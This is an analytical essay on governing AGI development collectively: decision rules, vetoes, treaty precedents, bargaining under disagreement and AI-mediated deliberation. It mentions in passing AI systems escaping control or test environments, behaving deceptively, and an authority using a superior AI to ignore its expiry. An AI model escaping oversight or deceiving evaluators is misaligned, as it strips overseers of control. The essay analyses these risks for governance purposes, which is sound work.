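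*The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discusses what would happen if a few labs came to dominate AI. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, believes open models are critical for security, innovation and competition. He objects to restricting those models, so his argument counts against a slowdown only if the slowdown includes such restrictions.

The American Conservative argues that only rich companies can afford heavy regulation. Safety rules that cost $50 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The magazine also questions whether evaluators are independent, saying that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Such payment gives an evaluator a reason to avoid offending its client, though it doesn't prove that the evaluator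 is lenient.

Amodei's proposal partly answers the charge. He prefers regulation that covers all leading American developers to a private pact, and The American Conservative concedes that his essay didn't mention open-source models. That omission would be strange if the aim were to get rid of open rivals. Anthropic could lose its lead in a six-month American pause without a ban on Chinese models, which are only four months behind. Nikesh Arora, the head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls pacing "a ninja move" but warns that it could give open-source AI an advantage, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026).

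Public regulation can still favour some companies, since companies can influence the law. thezvi reports in *AI #191* that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress similar to the proposed FRONTIER Act but weaker. This is some evidence that a company may use its influence to soften rules, which is a different danger from using rules against its rivals.

Calls for a slowdown also come from people below the top of AI companies. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the danger to a runaway nuclear chain reaction (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). This is fair evidence that the concern is sincere,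 though employees may also profit if their company does.

Thompson (2026) writes in *Frontier Overhangs* that a slowdown may be sincerely meant and still be strategically useful to the leading labs. It therefore makes more sense to examine the terms of a slowdown than the motives behind it. Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, supports independent evaluation but opposes limits that established labs negotiate, because "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective". By that standard, a limit on training the most capable models could be justified, but a ban on much weaker open models would need separate evidence of danger.

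### One central body or many

Governments that take over the task must decide whether to create one international body or divide the work among several. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares these options using the history of other treaties.

A central body has more political power than several separate ones and can prevent contradictory rules. The 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, although they are potent greenhouse gases, and countries took decades to resolve the conflict by amending it. Similarly, one AI body might encourage companies to publish models to make access fair while another tried to keep dangerous models secret. A central body is also cheaper to take part in. Small countries and charities can't afford to send experts to every meeting when dozens of organisations discuss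 AI.

Central bodies are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Felstead cites a finding that the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that trend continued, AI could complete tasks four times as long by the end of an eight-month negotiation, and about 500 times as long by the end of a three-year one like that for the Kyoto climate treaty.

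A central body can also be brittle, breaking or becoming useless when circumstances change. Its failure does more damage because so much depends on it, and an ineffective body may block better ones. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target. But Cihon and colleagues note that many bodies can favour the powerful too, because only the powerful can send representatives to all of them.

When several bodies govern the same issue, governments and companies can take it to whichever suits them, a practice known as forum shopping. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property away from a UN trade body, over the protests of poorer ones. An AI developer could likewise favour the body with the weakest safety tests. But forum shopping can also break a deadlock. Campaigners against landmines left a stalled UN forum and obtained a ban elsewhere, and opponents of autonomous weapons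 have threatened to do the same. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be better than many separate ones, but that a bad one might be worse.

### An authority that nobody can remove

A joint body with the power to stop dangerous projects could misuse that power, by accident or on purpose. Critch and Krueger give this warning about organisations that would protect the public from existential risks, for instance by monitoring who can build destructive technology or by ordering AI systems to shut down. Governments might also fail to agree on who should control such an organisation, and so never create it.

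Members who wanted to dissolve the authority would need some way to resist it, such as computing power outside its control. But that would also help a member cheat. If the authority had to approve the use of every large AI chip, as in Buterin's fallback plan, cheating would be hard, but the authority could also withhold approval from governments that voted to abolish it.

One answer is a sunset clause, under which the authority would lose its powers after, say, five years unless its members renewed them. This works only while the authority depends on its members for money, staff and force. If it had a far more capable AI than any of them, it could ignore the expiry date, much as Forethought fears that the first AGI project might keep its power. The renewal rule also matters, because one government could end the protection if renewal required unanimous consent, or keep the authority going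 if ending it did.

### Which harms a better design can prevent

Most of these harms come from particular arrangements and not from collaboration as such.

| Harm | Source | Design change |
|---|---|---|
| Fragility | Partly collaboration as such, since parties rely on each other | Keep independent tests alongside shared ones |
| Interference | Shared systems and simultaneous shutdowns | Share results instead of systems; arrange backups before a shutdown |
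| Groupthink | Mostly the way a group deliberates | Record each member's judgement before discussion; invite outside critics |
| Diffuse responsibility | Committees without clear duties | Let any member start a shutdown |
| Less competition | Any joint slowdown | Let public law set the limits; ban agreements on prices and customers |
| Protection of incumbents | Terms that companies write for themselves | Apply limits only to dangerous capabilities; let a public body choose and pay evaluators |
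| Slowness | Wide membership and a broad mandate | Begin with fewer parties and issues, then expand |
| Brittleness | Dependence on one fixed institution | Renegotiate at set intervals |
| Irremovable authority | Enforcement power that doesn't depend on members | Add an expiry date; leave money and force with members |

Reduced competition is the hardest of these harms to avoid, because a slowdown is meant to delay new models, including useful ones. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how dangerous the models are. An authority that can't be removed is easier to avoid if the race is an assurance game, which requires more inspection than enforcement. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the authority must be strong enough to punish its most powerful members.

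## Deciding by consensus: what a veto protects and what it costs

An authority strong enough to punish its most powerful members needs a rule for making decisions, and those members will probably demand a veto. Under a consensus rule every member has one, because a decision passes only if nobody objects. A veto protects each member from decisions that would harm it, but it also lets any member block a decision that would help all the others. Whether the protection is worth the risk of deadlock depends on how much harm a bad decision can do, how long the members can safely argue, and what happens while they disagree.

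### The two costs of a decision rule

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, ask which rule a sensible person would choose for a group before knowing what the group will have to decide. They weigh two costs. One is the harm that the group's decisions do to a member who disagrees with them. This harm is greatest when any single member can act in everyone's name. If any resident could order repairs to his own street at the town's expense, the town would spend far too much on streets. The harm shrinks as more members have to agree, and disappears when all of them must.

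The other cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises slowly at first as more members must agree, because the group can replace a member who asks for too much. Near unanimity it rises steeply, because the group needs everybody and each member can hold out for better terms. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs. *The Rule of Unanimity* notes that unanimity would always be best if reaching agreement took no time or effort. According to a companion chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, the best rule would be dictatorship if only that time and effort mattered.

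Suppose ten countries set up a joint body, and each member expects these costs:

| Members who must agree | Harm from unwelcome decisions | Cost of deciding | Total | Total if harm is ten times greater | Total if deciding costs ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 6 | 42 | 366 | 96 |
| 5 | 25 | 7 | 32 | 257 | 95 |
| 6 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 168 | 96 |
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 100 | 109 |
| 8 | 4 | 13 | 17 | 53 | 134 |
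| 9 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 30 | 201 |
| 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 400 |

With the original figures, the best rule requires eight members to agree. If decisions can do ten times as much harm, it requires nine, and if they can do more than twenty times as much, all ten. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on something close to unanimity wherever a group could take away their basic rights or property. If instead deciding takes ten times as much effort, the best rule requires only five.

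AGI-level transformation increases the harm from both bad decisions and late ones. A joint body might license a system that later escapes control, or approve terms that leave some members permanently at the mercy of others. Delay also does more harm, because AI keeps advancing while the delegates talk. If both harms grow tenfold, the best rule still requires eight votes. High stakes alone therefore don't justify a veto, and its supporters have to show that the harm from bad decisions has grown faster than the harm from late ones.

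By the same figures, a joint body can be more cumbersome and still be worth having when countries would lose more by acting alone. If each country would lose 30 if all acted alone, a body that needs six to nine of the ten votes is an improvement, but one that needs all ten is worse than having no body. If each would lose 50, even the unanimous body is worth joining.

Buchanan and Tullock assume that members don't know whether they will usually be on the winning or the losing side, so each prefers rules that are good for the average member. That assumption may not hold for AGI. Their argument fails if one group already dominates and expects to keep dominating, because that group has no selfish reason to give the others an equal say. A government that thinks it is "leading by a lot", in Trump's words, is in that position. Countries might find it easier to agree on voting rules while they are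 still unsure who will lead. A veto also protects only those who hold it, so five developers could agree unanimously on a step that endangers everybody else.

### Five actors and one mistake

Actors can cause harm without being selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several actors who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take some step alone. Each estimates the step's value, with some random error. A harmful step goes ahead if even one of them overestimates its value enough to think it worthwhile. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be further from the truth the more actors there are. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. One landowner, Thomas Austin, did so because he thought a few would do little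 harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of *N* actors wrongly judges a harmful step to be safe with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five actors and a 10% chance of error, the harmful step goes ahead 41% of the time. A voting rule lowers this risk, but it also affects good proposals. The table assumes that each actor recognises a beneficial step 90% of the time.

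| Rule | A harmful step goes ahead | A beneficial step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor can take it | 41% | 99.999% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring unanimity blocks almost every harmful step, but it also blocks 41% of the good ones, because one mistaken pessimist can veto them. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Their example is international treaties that take effect only if every signatory ratifies them. One remedy they discuss is a majority vote, which does well in their model because one extreme estimate can't decide the result.

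Unanimity is sometimes the better choice, though. If harmful and beneficial proposals are equally common, moving from a majority to unanimity stops an additional 0.86% of the harmful ones and loses an additional 40% of the beneficial ones. That is worthwhile if the damage from a harmful proposal is more than about 47 times the benefit of a good one. The ratio is far lower than that for releasing a slightly faster chatbot, but probably higher for building a system that might kill everyone. This supports Buchanan and Tullock's case for near-unanimity where a decision could do severe harm.

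The numbers also depend on mistakes being independent. If all five rely on one evaluator that wrongly passes the harmful step 10% of the time, the step goes ahead 10% of the time under all three rules. A veto therefore adds protection only if those who hold it look at the evidence separately.

It also matters who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that limiting the vote to those able to take the step could bias the result, since some people lack the ability only because they thought the step was a bad idea and never prepared for it. A vote among the leading AI developers, for example, would leave out researchers who refused to work on AGI because they considered it too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues also question whether an actor should have a vote if it intends to go ahead whatever the result.

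*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that it is not at all clear history would have gone better if everyone had deferred to the group. Most officials with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret American documents on the Vietnam War, presumably opposed leaking them, but Daniel Ellsberg did so anyway. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some rebellion did them good. Historical examples are also a poor guide to mistakes that leave no survivors. The objection to deference is stronger for publishing research or exposing a company's wrongdoing, where the usual danger is that people stay silent.

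### What happens if nobody agrees

In both accounts so far, a proposal fails unless enough members support it. With AGI, the present default is often the reverse, and a company may go ahead unless its government, or several governments together, stop it. Suppose the same five actors are deciding on a dangerous training run. The run goes ahead 0.001% of the time if all five must consent to it, but 41% of the time if all five must agree to stop it. Both rules require consensus and give every actor a veto, but the first favours the most cautious actor and the second favours the fastest.

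A government that offers to discuss AGI "by consensus" has said little until it explains whether development will continue during the talks. If it does, a party that wants to race loses nothing by agreeing to negotiate and then objecting to every draft. If development above some level must wait for approval, that party has to persuade the others. The second arrangement is hard to reach because the initial agreement to wait must overcome the objections of those who want to go ahead.

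Once an agreement exists, the veto can favor members who want to keep it. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, describe this happening with the UN sanctions on Iraq. In 1990 any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions. Once they were imposed, lifting them required a new decision, so any permanent member could keep them in force. A moratorium on superintelligence without an end date would work the same way, and the most worried member would decide how long it lasted. Governments that foresee this may refuse to sign, or may insist on an expiry date so that those who want to resume development can veto an extension.

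The order of votes can matter too. Suppose one state prefers strict inspection of data centres and another prefers light inspection, but both would accept either rather than have none. If they vote on strict inspection first, the state that prefers light inspection vetoes it, knowing that the other will then settle for the light version. If they vote on light inspection first, the other state vetoes it and gets the strict version. Whoever chairs the meeting and sets the agenda can therefore have a good deal of influence, even when everybody has a veto.

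### The case for a veto and the case against it

Supporters of consensus argue that it makes decisions legitimate, encourages compliance and protects weaker states. A small country with no advanced AI companies can't threaten sanctions, but under a consensus rule it can block terms that would leave it without access to the technology. Outvoting a state whose cooperation is essential may also achieve little, because states can usually leave a treaty or quietly evade it.

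These advantages are smaller in practice than they look. On legitimacy, Gould (2016) finds that consensus has spread among international organisations at least partly because politicians in democracies want to strike bargains in relative secrecy. If no vote is recorded, citizens may never learn whether their own government objected. On compliance, states tend to veto what they don't intend to do, so treaties adopted by consensus may have good compliance records partly because they require little. On protecting the weak, a poor country may hesitate to veto what a powerful country wants if it depends on that country for loans or chips.

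The main drawbacks of a veto are hold-up and delay. Suppose an agreement would gain each of ten countries 10. If all ten must consent, one country can demand up to 90 for its signature, the combined gain of the other nine. If two countries each demand 50, the remaining eight gain only 80 and can't pay the 100, so an agreement worth 100 collapses. If only nine votes were needed, nine countries could go ahead without the tenth. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that unanimity rewards stubbornness and may make agreement almost impossible in large groups.

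Delay is particularly damaging to rules that depend on the state of the technology. Ball estimates that an expensive AI capability costs a tenth as much about a year later. At that rate, if negotiators based a limit on the cost of training a dangerous model and then took two years to agree on it, the limit would be about 100 times too high when it took effect.

In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal combined these problems in what he called the law of the least ambitious programme. If an arrangement needs every important party's consent and is not tied to other bargains, it will go no further than the least enthusiastic party accepts. Hovi and Sprinz show that the law has exceptions. It assumes, for instance, that without an agreement each state acts alone. If a joint rule already exists and continues by default, a veto protects that rule, however ambitious it is. In 1996–97, for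 example, Britain wanted to curb the powers of the European Court of Justice but could not get the unanimous support it needed.

Reluctant states sometimes give way. In the 1980s Britain was the least ambitious member in European talks on pollution from large power plants, but it gave way after other governments won over its allies with compensation. Talks on exhaust standards for small cars also stalled under the unanimity rule, but there the same governments reached an ambitious agreement only after switching to majority voting.

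Underdal later restricted his law to parties whose participation is indispensable. For AGI, this restriction matters more than the voting rule. If one reckless developer could cause a disaster, every country capable of hosting one is indispensable and can hold out for better terms, whether or not the treaty gives it a veto. Majority voting removes the veto of countries the others could manage without, but not the leverage of a country that can build AGI and is willing to stay outside the treaty.

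### Autonomous weapons and the word "negotiate"

The clearest recent test of consensus concerns weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human control. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that decides by consensus. In October 2026, a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough, called for negotiations on an instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), 163 states supported the resolution.

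The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations on binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

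*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold favours a treaty, but other reports confirm the main points. The proposal began as a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening objectors had put alternatives beside all its important words. On Friday the draft became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define. During the night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone from the draft by half past three.

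A two-year process survived, in which government experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference president, Julien Thoeni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He called the outcome a significant achievement, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding treaty remained possible. After the meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) expressed regret that there was no clear mandate to negotiate.

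This is strong evidence for Underdal's law. About 100 governments agreed on what they wanted, a few objected, and the text moved step by step towards the objectors' position. It is weaker evidence that a different voting rule would have limited the weapons. The majority could leave the convention and write its own treaty, as the campaign against landmines did, and Løvold thinks states that want legal rules will now have to do so. But such a treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined, and Reuters counts all three among the big arms producers. The consensus rule prevented the majority from getting a clear text and probably delayed it by several years, but the main producers' refusal would have been a problem under any rule.

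The meeting also supports Gould's point about secrecy. Løvold reports that the decisive bargaining took place in a closed meeting, and Reuters reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections. The public knows who struck out which words mainly because diplomats talked to reporters.

### How the ozone treaty lets countries outvote one another

By contrast, the *Montreal Protocol* of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds majority if every effort to reach consensus has failed. The new limits are "binding on all Parties", including any that voted against them, and normally take effect six months after the official notice, according to the treaty text in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

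Originally, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users extra weight. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, replaced this consumption requirement with two separate majorities, one among developing countries and the other among the rest. If 110 developing and 40 richer countries vote, the developing countries could reach two thirds by themselves, but they would still need the votes of 21 richer ones. Either group can therefore block a decision, but no single country can.

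The members have used the procedure often. The list in UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* begins with their second meeting and includes changes agreed in 1992, 1995 and 1997. The UN (2018) described the ozone layer as healing and expected it to recover by about the middle of the century. As far as is publicly known, the members have always reached consensus and never held the vote. The possibility of a vote may have helped, because a country that expects to lose has reason to compromise, but nobody can tell how much of the progress it explains. Industry also found substitutes for the worst chemicals, which made agreement much easier.

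When they joined, countries agreed that others might later outvote them on the details. Buchanan and Tullock similarly assume unanimity for choosing the rules but not for every decision under them. An AI treaty could also let members vote on its technical limits, which would need revision far more often than limits on refrigerants. Adding a new chemical, however, requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Under a similar AI treaty, countries might adjust a limit on computing power quickly but still take years to cover a new training method.

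Separate majorities would also work less well for AGI. Members might be divided into the countries with the most advanced AI and all the others. If only the United States and China were in the first group, a majority of that group would require both of them, so each would again have a veto.

### Declarations that governments can decline to sign

Governments that dislike a declaration at the AI summits can decline to sign it. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement calling for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. The other governments could have adopted something stronger among themselves, but their statement contained no binding limit on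 any developer. A text can be weak even when no government has a veto, since the governments that signed this one may not have wanted more.

More than 80 countries and organisations, this time including both the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives, which fits Underdal's law, since the most reluctant government rejoined and the commitments stayed mild. But India had also planned the summit around wider access to AI and its practical benefits, so American reluctance is not the only possible reason for the mild commitments.

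In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual forum for governments and others, and a scientific panel on AI. It did so by consensus, without a vote. The agreed mandate excludes military uses, the subject on which the great powers were least likely to compromise. Even so, Kratsios rejected central international control of AI a month later. When the Assembly voted to appoint the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel could go ahead anyway because scientists don't need American permission to assess published evidence, though they can't inspect an American company's unreleased models without it.

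### A code of practice without vetoes

The European Union gave the parties even less control over drafting. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can meet them. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the code. They collected comments from about a thousand participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, and published several drafts before the final version of July 2025. Companies could argue and lobby, but none could stop the chairs from finishing the text.

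OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter asks developers of the most capable models to assess four dangers in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Earlier drafts had also listed large-scale illegal discrimination. Participants without a veto could evidently still get the text changed, but a single objector could not remove its substance as Russia did in Geneva.

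The code is better evidence for having independent chairs draft rules than for doing without consent. The Act had already settled the main dispute against the companies, and a company that refuses to sign the code must still show regulators that it meets its legal duties. Meta rejected the code but was still bound by the Act, so its refusal gave it little power over the others. A country that rejects an AGI treaty would have no comparable law binding it.

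## Finding agreement when aims conflict

If no law can make a country join an agreement, it will join only if it prefers the terms to staying out. Whether negotiators can find such terms depends on what the disagreement is about. Suppose two governments disagree over a limit on the size of training runs. If one puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and the other at 20%, they disagree about facts, and new evidence could bring them closer. If the limit would cost one of them most of its export income, their interests conflict, and a concession on another subject might make up for the loss. If one thinks that nobody may gamble with human survival, while the other thinks it wrong to keep new medicines from sick people, they disagree about values, and evidence or money will do little to settle the disagreement.

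Real disputes mix facts, interests and values, and negotiators sometimes disguise one as another. A company that would lose money by delaying a model has a reason to insist that the model is safe. More safety research won't end that argument if the company's real objection is the cost.

### Trading one issue for another

Suppose party A wants wide access to the gains from AI and no limits on the speed of development, while party B would rather not share the gains and wants strict limits. A values getting its way on access at 8 and on speed at 2. B values speed at 8 and access at 2. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets half of 8 and half of 2, for a total of 5. If A gets all it wants on access and B gets all it wants on speed, each gets 8.

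The improvement comes entirely from their different priorities. If both valued each issue at 5, trading would give them 5 each, the same as meeting halfway. Such trades also offer a way around Underdal's law, which covers only arrangements not tied to other bargains. A reluctant state may accept stricter limits than it would like in return for something it wants more.

But bargaining rewards exaggeration. If A convinces B that A could get 8.5 without an agreement, B may also give up half of the speed issue. A then gets 9 and B gets 4, which B will accept if it expects less than 4 without an agreement. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this incentive to exaggerate as an unsolved problem for anyone negotiating over a shared AI system.

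A party with nothing to trade can offer a side payment, meaning money or some other benefit in return for consent. If a speed limit is worth 12 to party B and costs party A 4, any payment from B to A between 4 and 12 leaves both better off.

Side payments can fail when the parties are too confident of winning. Suppose two countries are racing for a prize worth 100, and the race has a 20% chance of destroying it. If they cooperate, they have the full 100 to divide. A country that thinks it has an even chance of winning values the race at 40, so half the prize is a better deal. If both countries think they have a 90% chance of winning, each values the race at 72. They would need 144 between them to agree, but they have only 100. With a 20% risk of destruction, no division works once the chances they give themselves add up to more than 125%.

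In the extreme case, a country is certain of winning and trusts its own precautions completely. It values the race at 100, so its rival can't offer a large enough share of the prize to make it stop.

Even a less confident leader may prefer to wait. Ansell and Gash's *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* cites earlier research suggesting that parties who think their power is rising are unlikely to bind themselves. Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead before negotiating follows this logic. If both sides expect to be stronger next year, both have a reason to postpone the talks.

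### Betting on who is right

Governments that disagree about facts can pool their evidence, and if they still disagree, they can bet. Critch wanted to make joint ownership of a powerful AI system more attractive to two nations than building rival systems. He studied Pareto optimal policies, where no change could help one party without hurting the other. Such a policy can give each party's interests a fixed weight if the parties share beliefs, but if their beliefs differ, fixed weights exclude some arrangements that both would prefer.

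*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An even split gives them 20 each. But they could tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this bet to the even split.

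A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. It always gives Bob the cake if Alice's weight is below one third, always gives it to Alice if her weight is above two thirds, and always cuts it in half if her weight is in between. A Pareto optimal policy instead multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what actually happened, so influence shifts towards the party whose predictions prove right.

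Suppose two states share an AI system and start with a weight of 1 each. One puts the chance of a serious accident in any given year at 30%, the other at 10%. If an accident happens in the first year, the weights become 0.3 and 0.1, and the more worried state has 75% of the total. If three years pass without an accident instead, the weights become 0.7³ and 0.9³, and the more worried state's share falls from 50% to 32%.

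A treaty could do something similar without a shared machine, by automatically tightening limits after an accident and relaxing them after several years without one. The confident state could sign because it expects no accident, and the worried state because it expects one. This would help with the earlier problem, in which two developers disagree about the danger and the less worried one determines how fast both move.

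But the benefit depends on both parties keeping their original beliefs, and they can't both be right. Once the robot has seen the cake, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas an even split would have given each 20. An observer who thought the two colours equally likely would expect the bet to give each person only 15.

The loser then has little reason to honour the contract. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach helps only if the parties keep to the agreement after its bets are settled. A confident state whose share had fallen to 25% might do better by leaving and building its own system. Critch also notes that his result ignores what each party could get by walking away. Even a policy that serves one party and disregards the other can be Pareto optimal. Guaranteeing the loser a minimum would give up part of the bet but make the agreement more likely to last.

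Another problem with bets about AGI is that nobody can collect on a correct prediction of human extinction. The parties would have to bet on earlier warning signs, such as a model escaping from its test environment, and agree beforehand on what counts as one. They should also learn what they can from each other before settling for a bet. If a government knows that its rival has run safety tests, it should want to see the results before betting against it. Critch suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in exchange for such information. He proves that contracts of this kind can look better to both sides when they sign, but his theorem isn't evidence that governments would keep them.

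### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People who disagree about values can sometimes support the same measure for different reasons. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorised agreement". For example, judges with opposed philosophies may reach the same verdict without settling which philosophy is right.

Stix and Maas recommend this approach for AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They were concerned about a division between people who study AI's present harms and people who worry about more uncertain long-term dangers. They argue that the two groups can cooperate on urgent shared issues without compromising their own goals. For instance, without agreeing on which danger matters more, both might support independent testing before a model's release, one to find discrimination and the other to find signs that people could lose control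 of the system.

Such an agreement is weakest in situations that its text doesn't cover. If a new model passes every test for discrimination but behaves deceptively, the two groups may disagree about whether to release it, and they have no common purpose to guide them. The wording therefore has to be more precise than it would between parties who share a purpose. By this standard, the understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions is fragile, because it has no published text and the two governments may have different reasons for wanting human control.

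### Experiments with mediated deliberation

Researchers have also tested whether AI can help people with different values find a position they share. Google DeepMind built a system of language models called the Habermas Machine, named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom.

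Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted possible group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system held a simulated election to choose which ones to show. The members ranked these statements, criticised the winner in writing and then ranked revised versions. The round took about 15 minutes.

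For comparison, the researchers randomly picked one person in each of 75 groups of six to act as mediator. These mediators received some training and a bonus for statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. In other experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in about two thirds of cases. Members' views also moved closer together after AI mediation, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

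This is good evidence that ordinary people can find common ground on divisive questions faster than one might expect. It is weaker evidence about negotiations between governments. The human mediators were not professionals, and their groups could not criticise the statements and get a revised version. The participants also had almost nothing to lose by endorsing a compromise. Tessler and colleagues say that users must be prepared to contribute in good faith, but a government bargaining over AGI would have strong reasons to misstate its position.

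A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, examines how fair the machine is. When given the opinions, the machine weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but after the criticisms were added, it gave minorities more than their share. That may protect people who would otherwise go unheard, but it could also encourage negotiators to complain strategically. The essay warns that the machine may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write in standard English. In a treaty negotiation, a similar bias could favour the countries whose languages the machine handles best.

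Another experiment let the public help decide how an AI system should behave. Anthropic trains its models on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked members of the public to propose guidelines and vote on them. The researchers used the votes to select guidelines, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on those principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says this model performed as well as, or even better than, one trained on the company's own constitution, but calls the process a kind of majority rule. A minority can therefore end up with a model that follows principles it rejects.

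Good overall performance also doesn't prove that the model obeys each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow specific principles. Someone giving up other demands to get one principle into the constitution would want to know how closely the model follows that principle before agreeing.

### What research on public policy has found

Collaboration between opponents has a much longer record in public policy than in AI. Ansell and Gash reviewed 137 cases, with American examples and disputes over natural resources overrepresented. They identify several conditions that help collaboration succeed:

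- **The parties depend on one another.** Bitter opponents have worked together when neither could get what it wanted alone. Parties who trusted each other have sometimes failed because acting alone was easier.
- **Power is not too uneven.** In Ontario, firms undermined joint policymaking on job training and workplace safety because they had informal access to senior officials. Where such an imbalance exists, somebody has to strengthen the weaker parties.
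- **The parties trust each other, or can learn to.** After a history of hostility, they need time and some early successes. If nobody can foresee any such successes, Ansell and Gash advise against starting.
- **No party has a better place to take its case.** In Nevada, talks about protecting a tortoise succeeded after a court refused to overturn its emergency listing as endangered. Opponents of the listing could then no longer hope to win in court.

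They also consider face-to-face dialogue necessary, though not sufficient. The Habermas Machine reduced disagreement without it, but its users didn't have to work together afterwards.

Few of the 137 studies measured whether collaboration led to better policy. Most assessed whether the parties negotiated in good faith, reached consensus or were satisfied with the process. Ansell and Gash therefore could not say whether collaboration works better than leaving decisions to officials or to a contest between interest groups.

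In *Pathways to Implementation*, Jens Newig, Nicolas Jager and their colleagues later compared the quality of the decisions themselves across 307 cases of environmental decision-making. They found that participation generally led to stricter environmental provisions, especially when communication was intense and participants had real decision-making power. But in a study of what participants learn from one another, Newig and Jager found no significant effect of learning on environmental outcomes after accounting for other features of the process.

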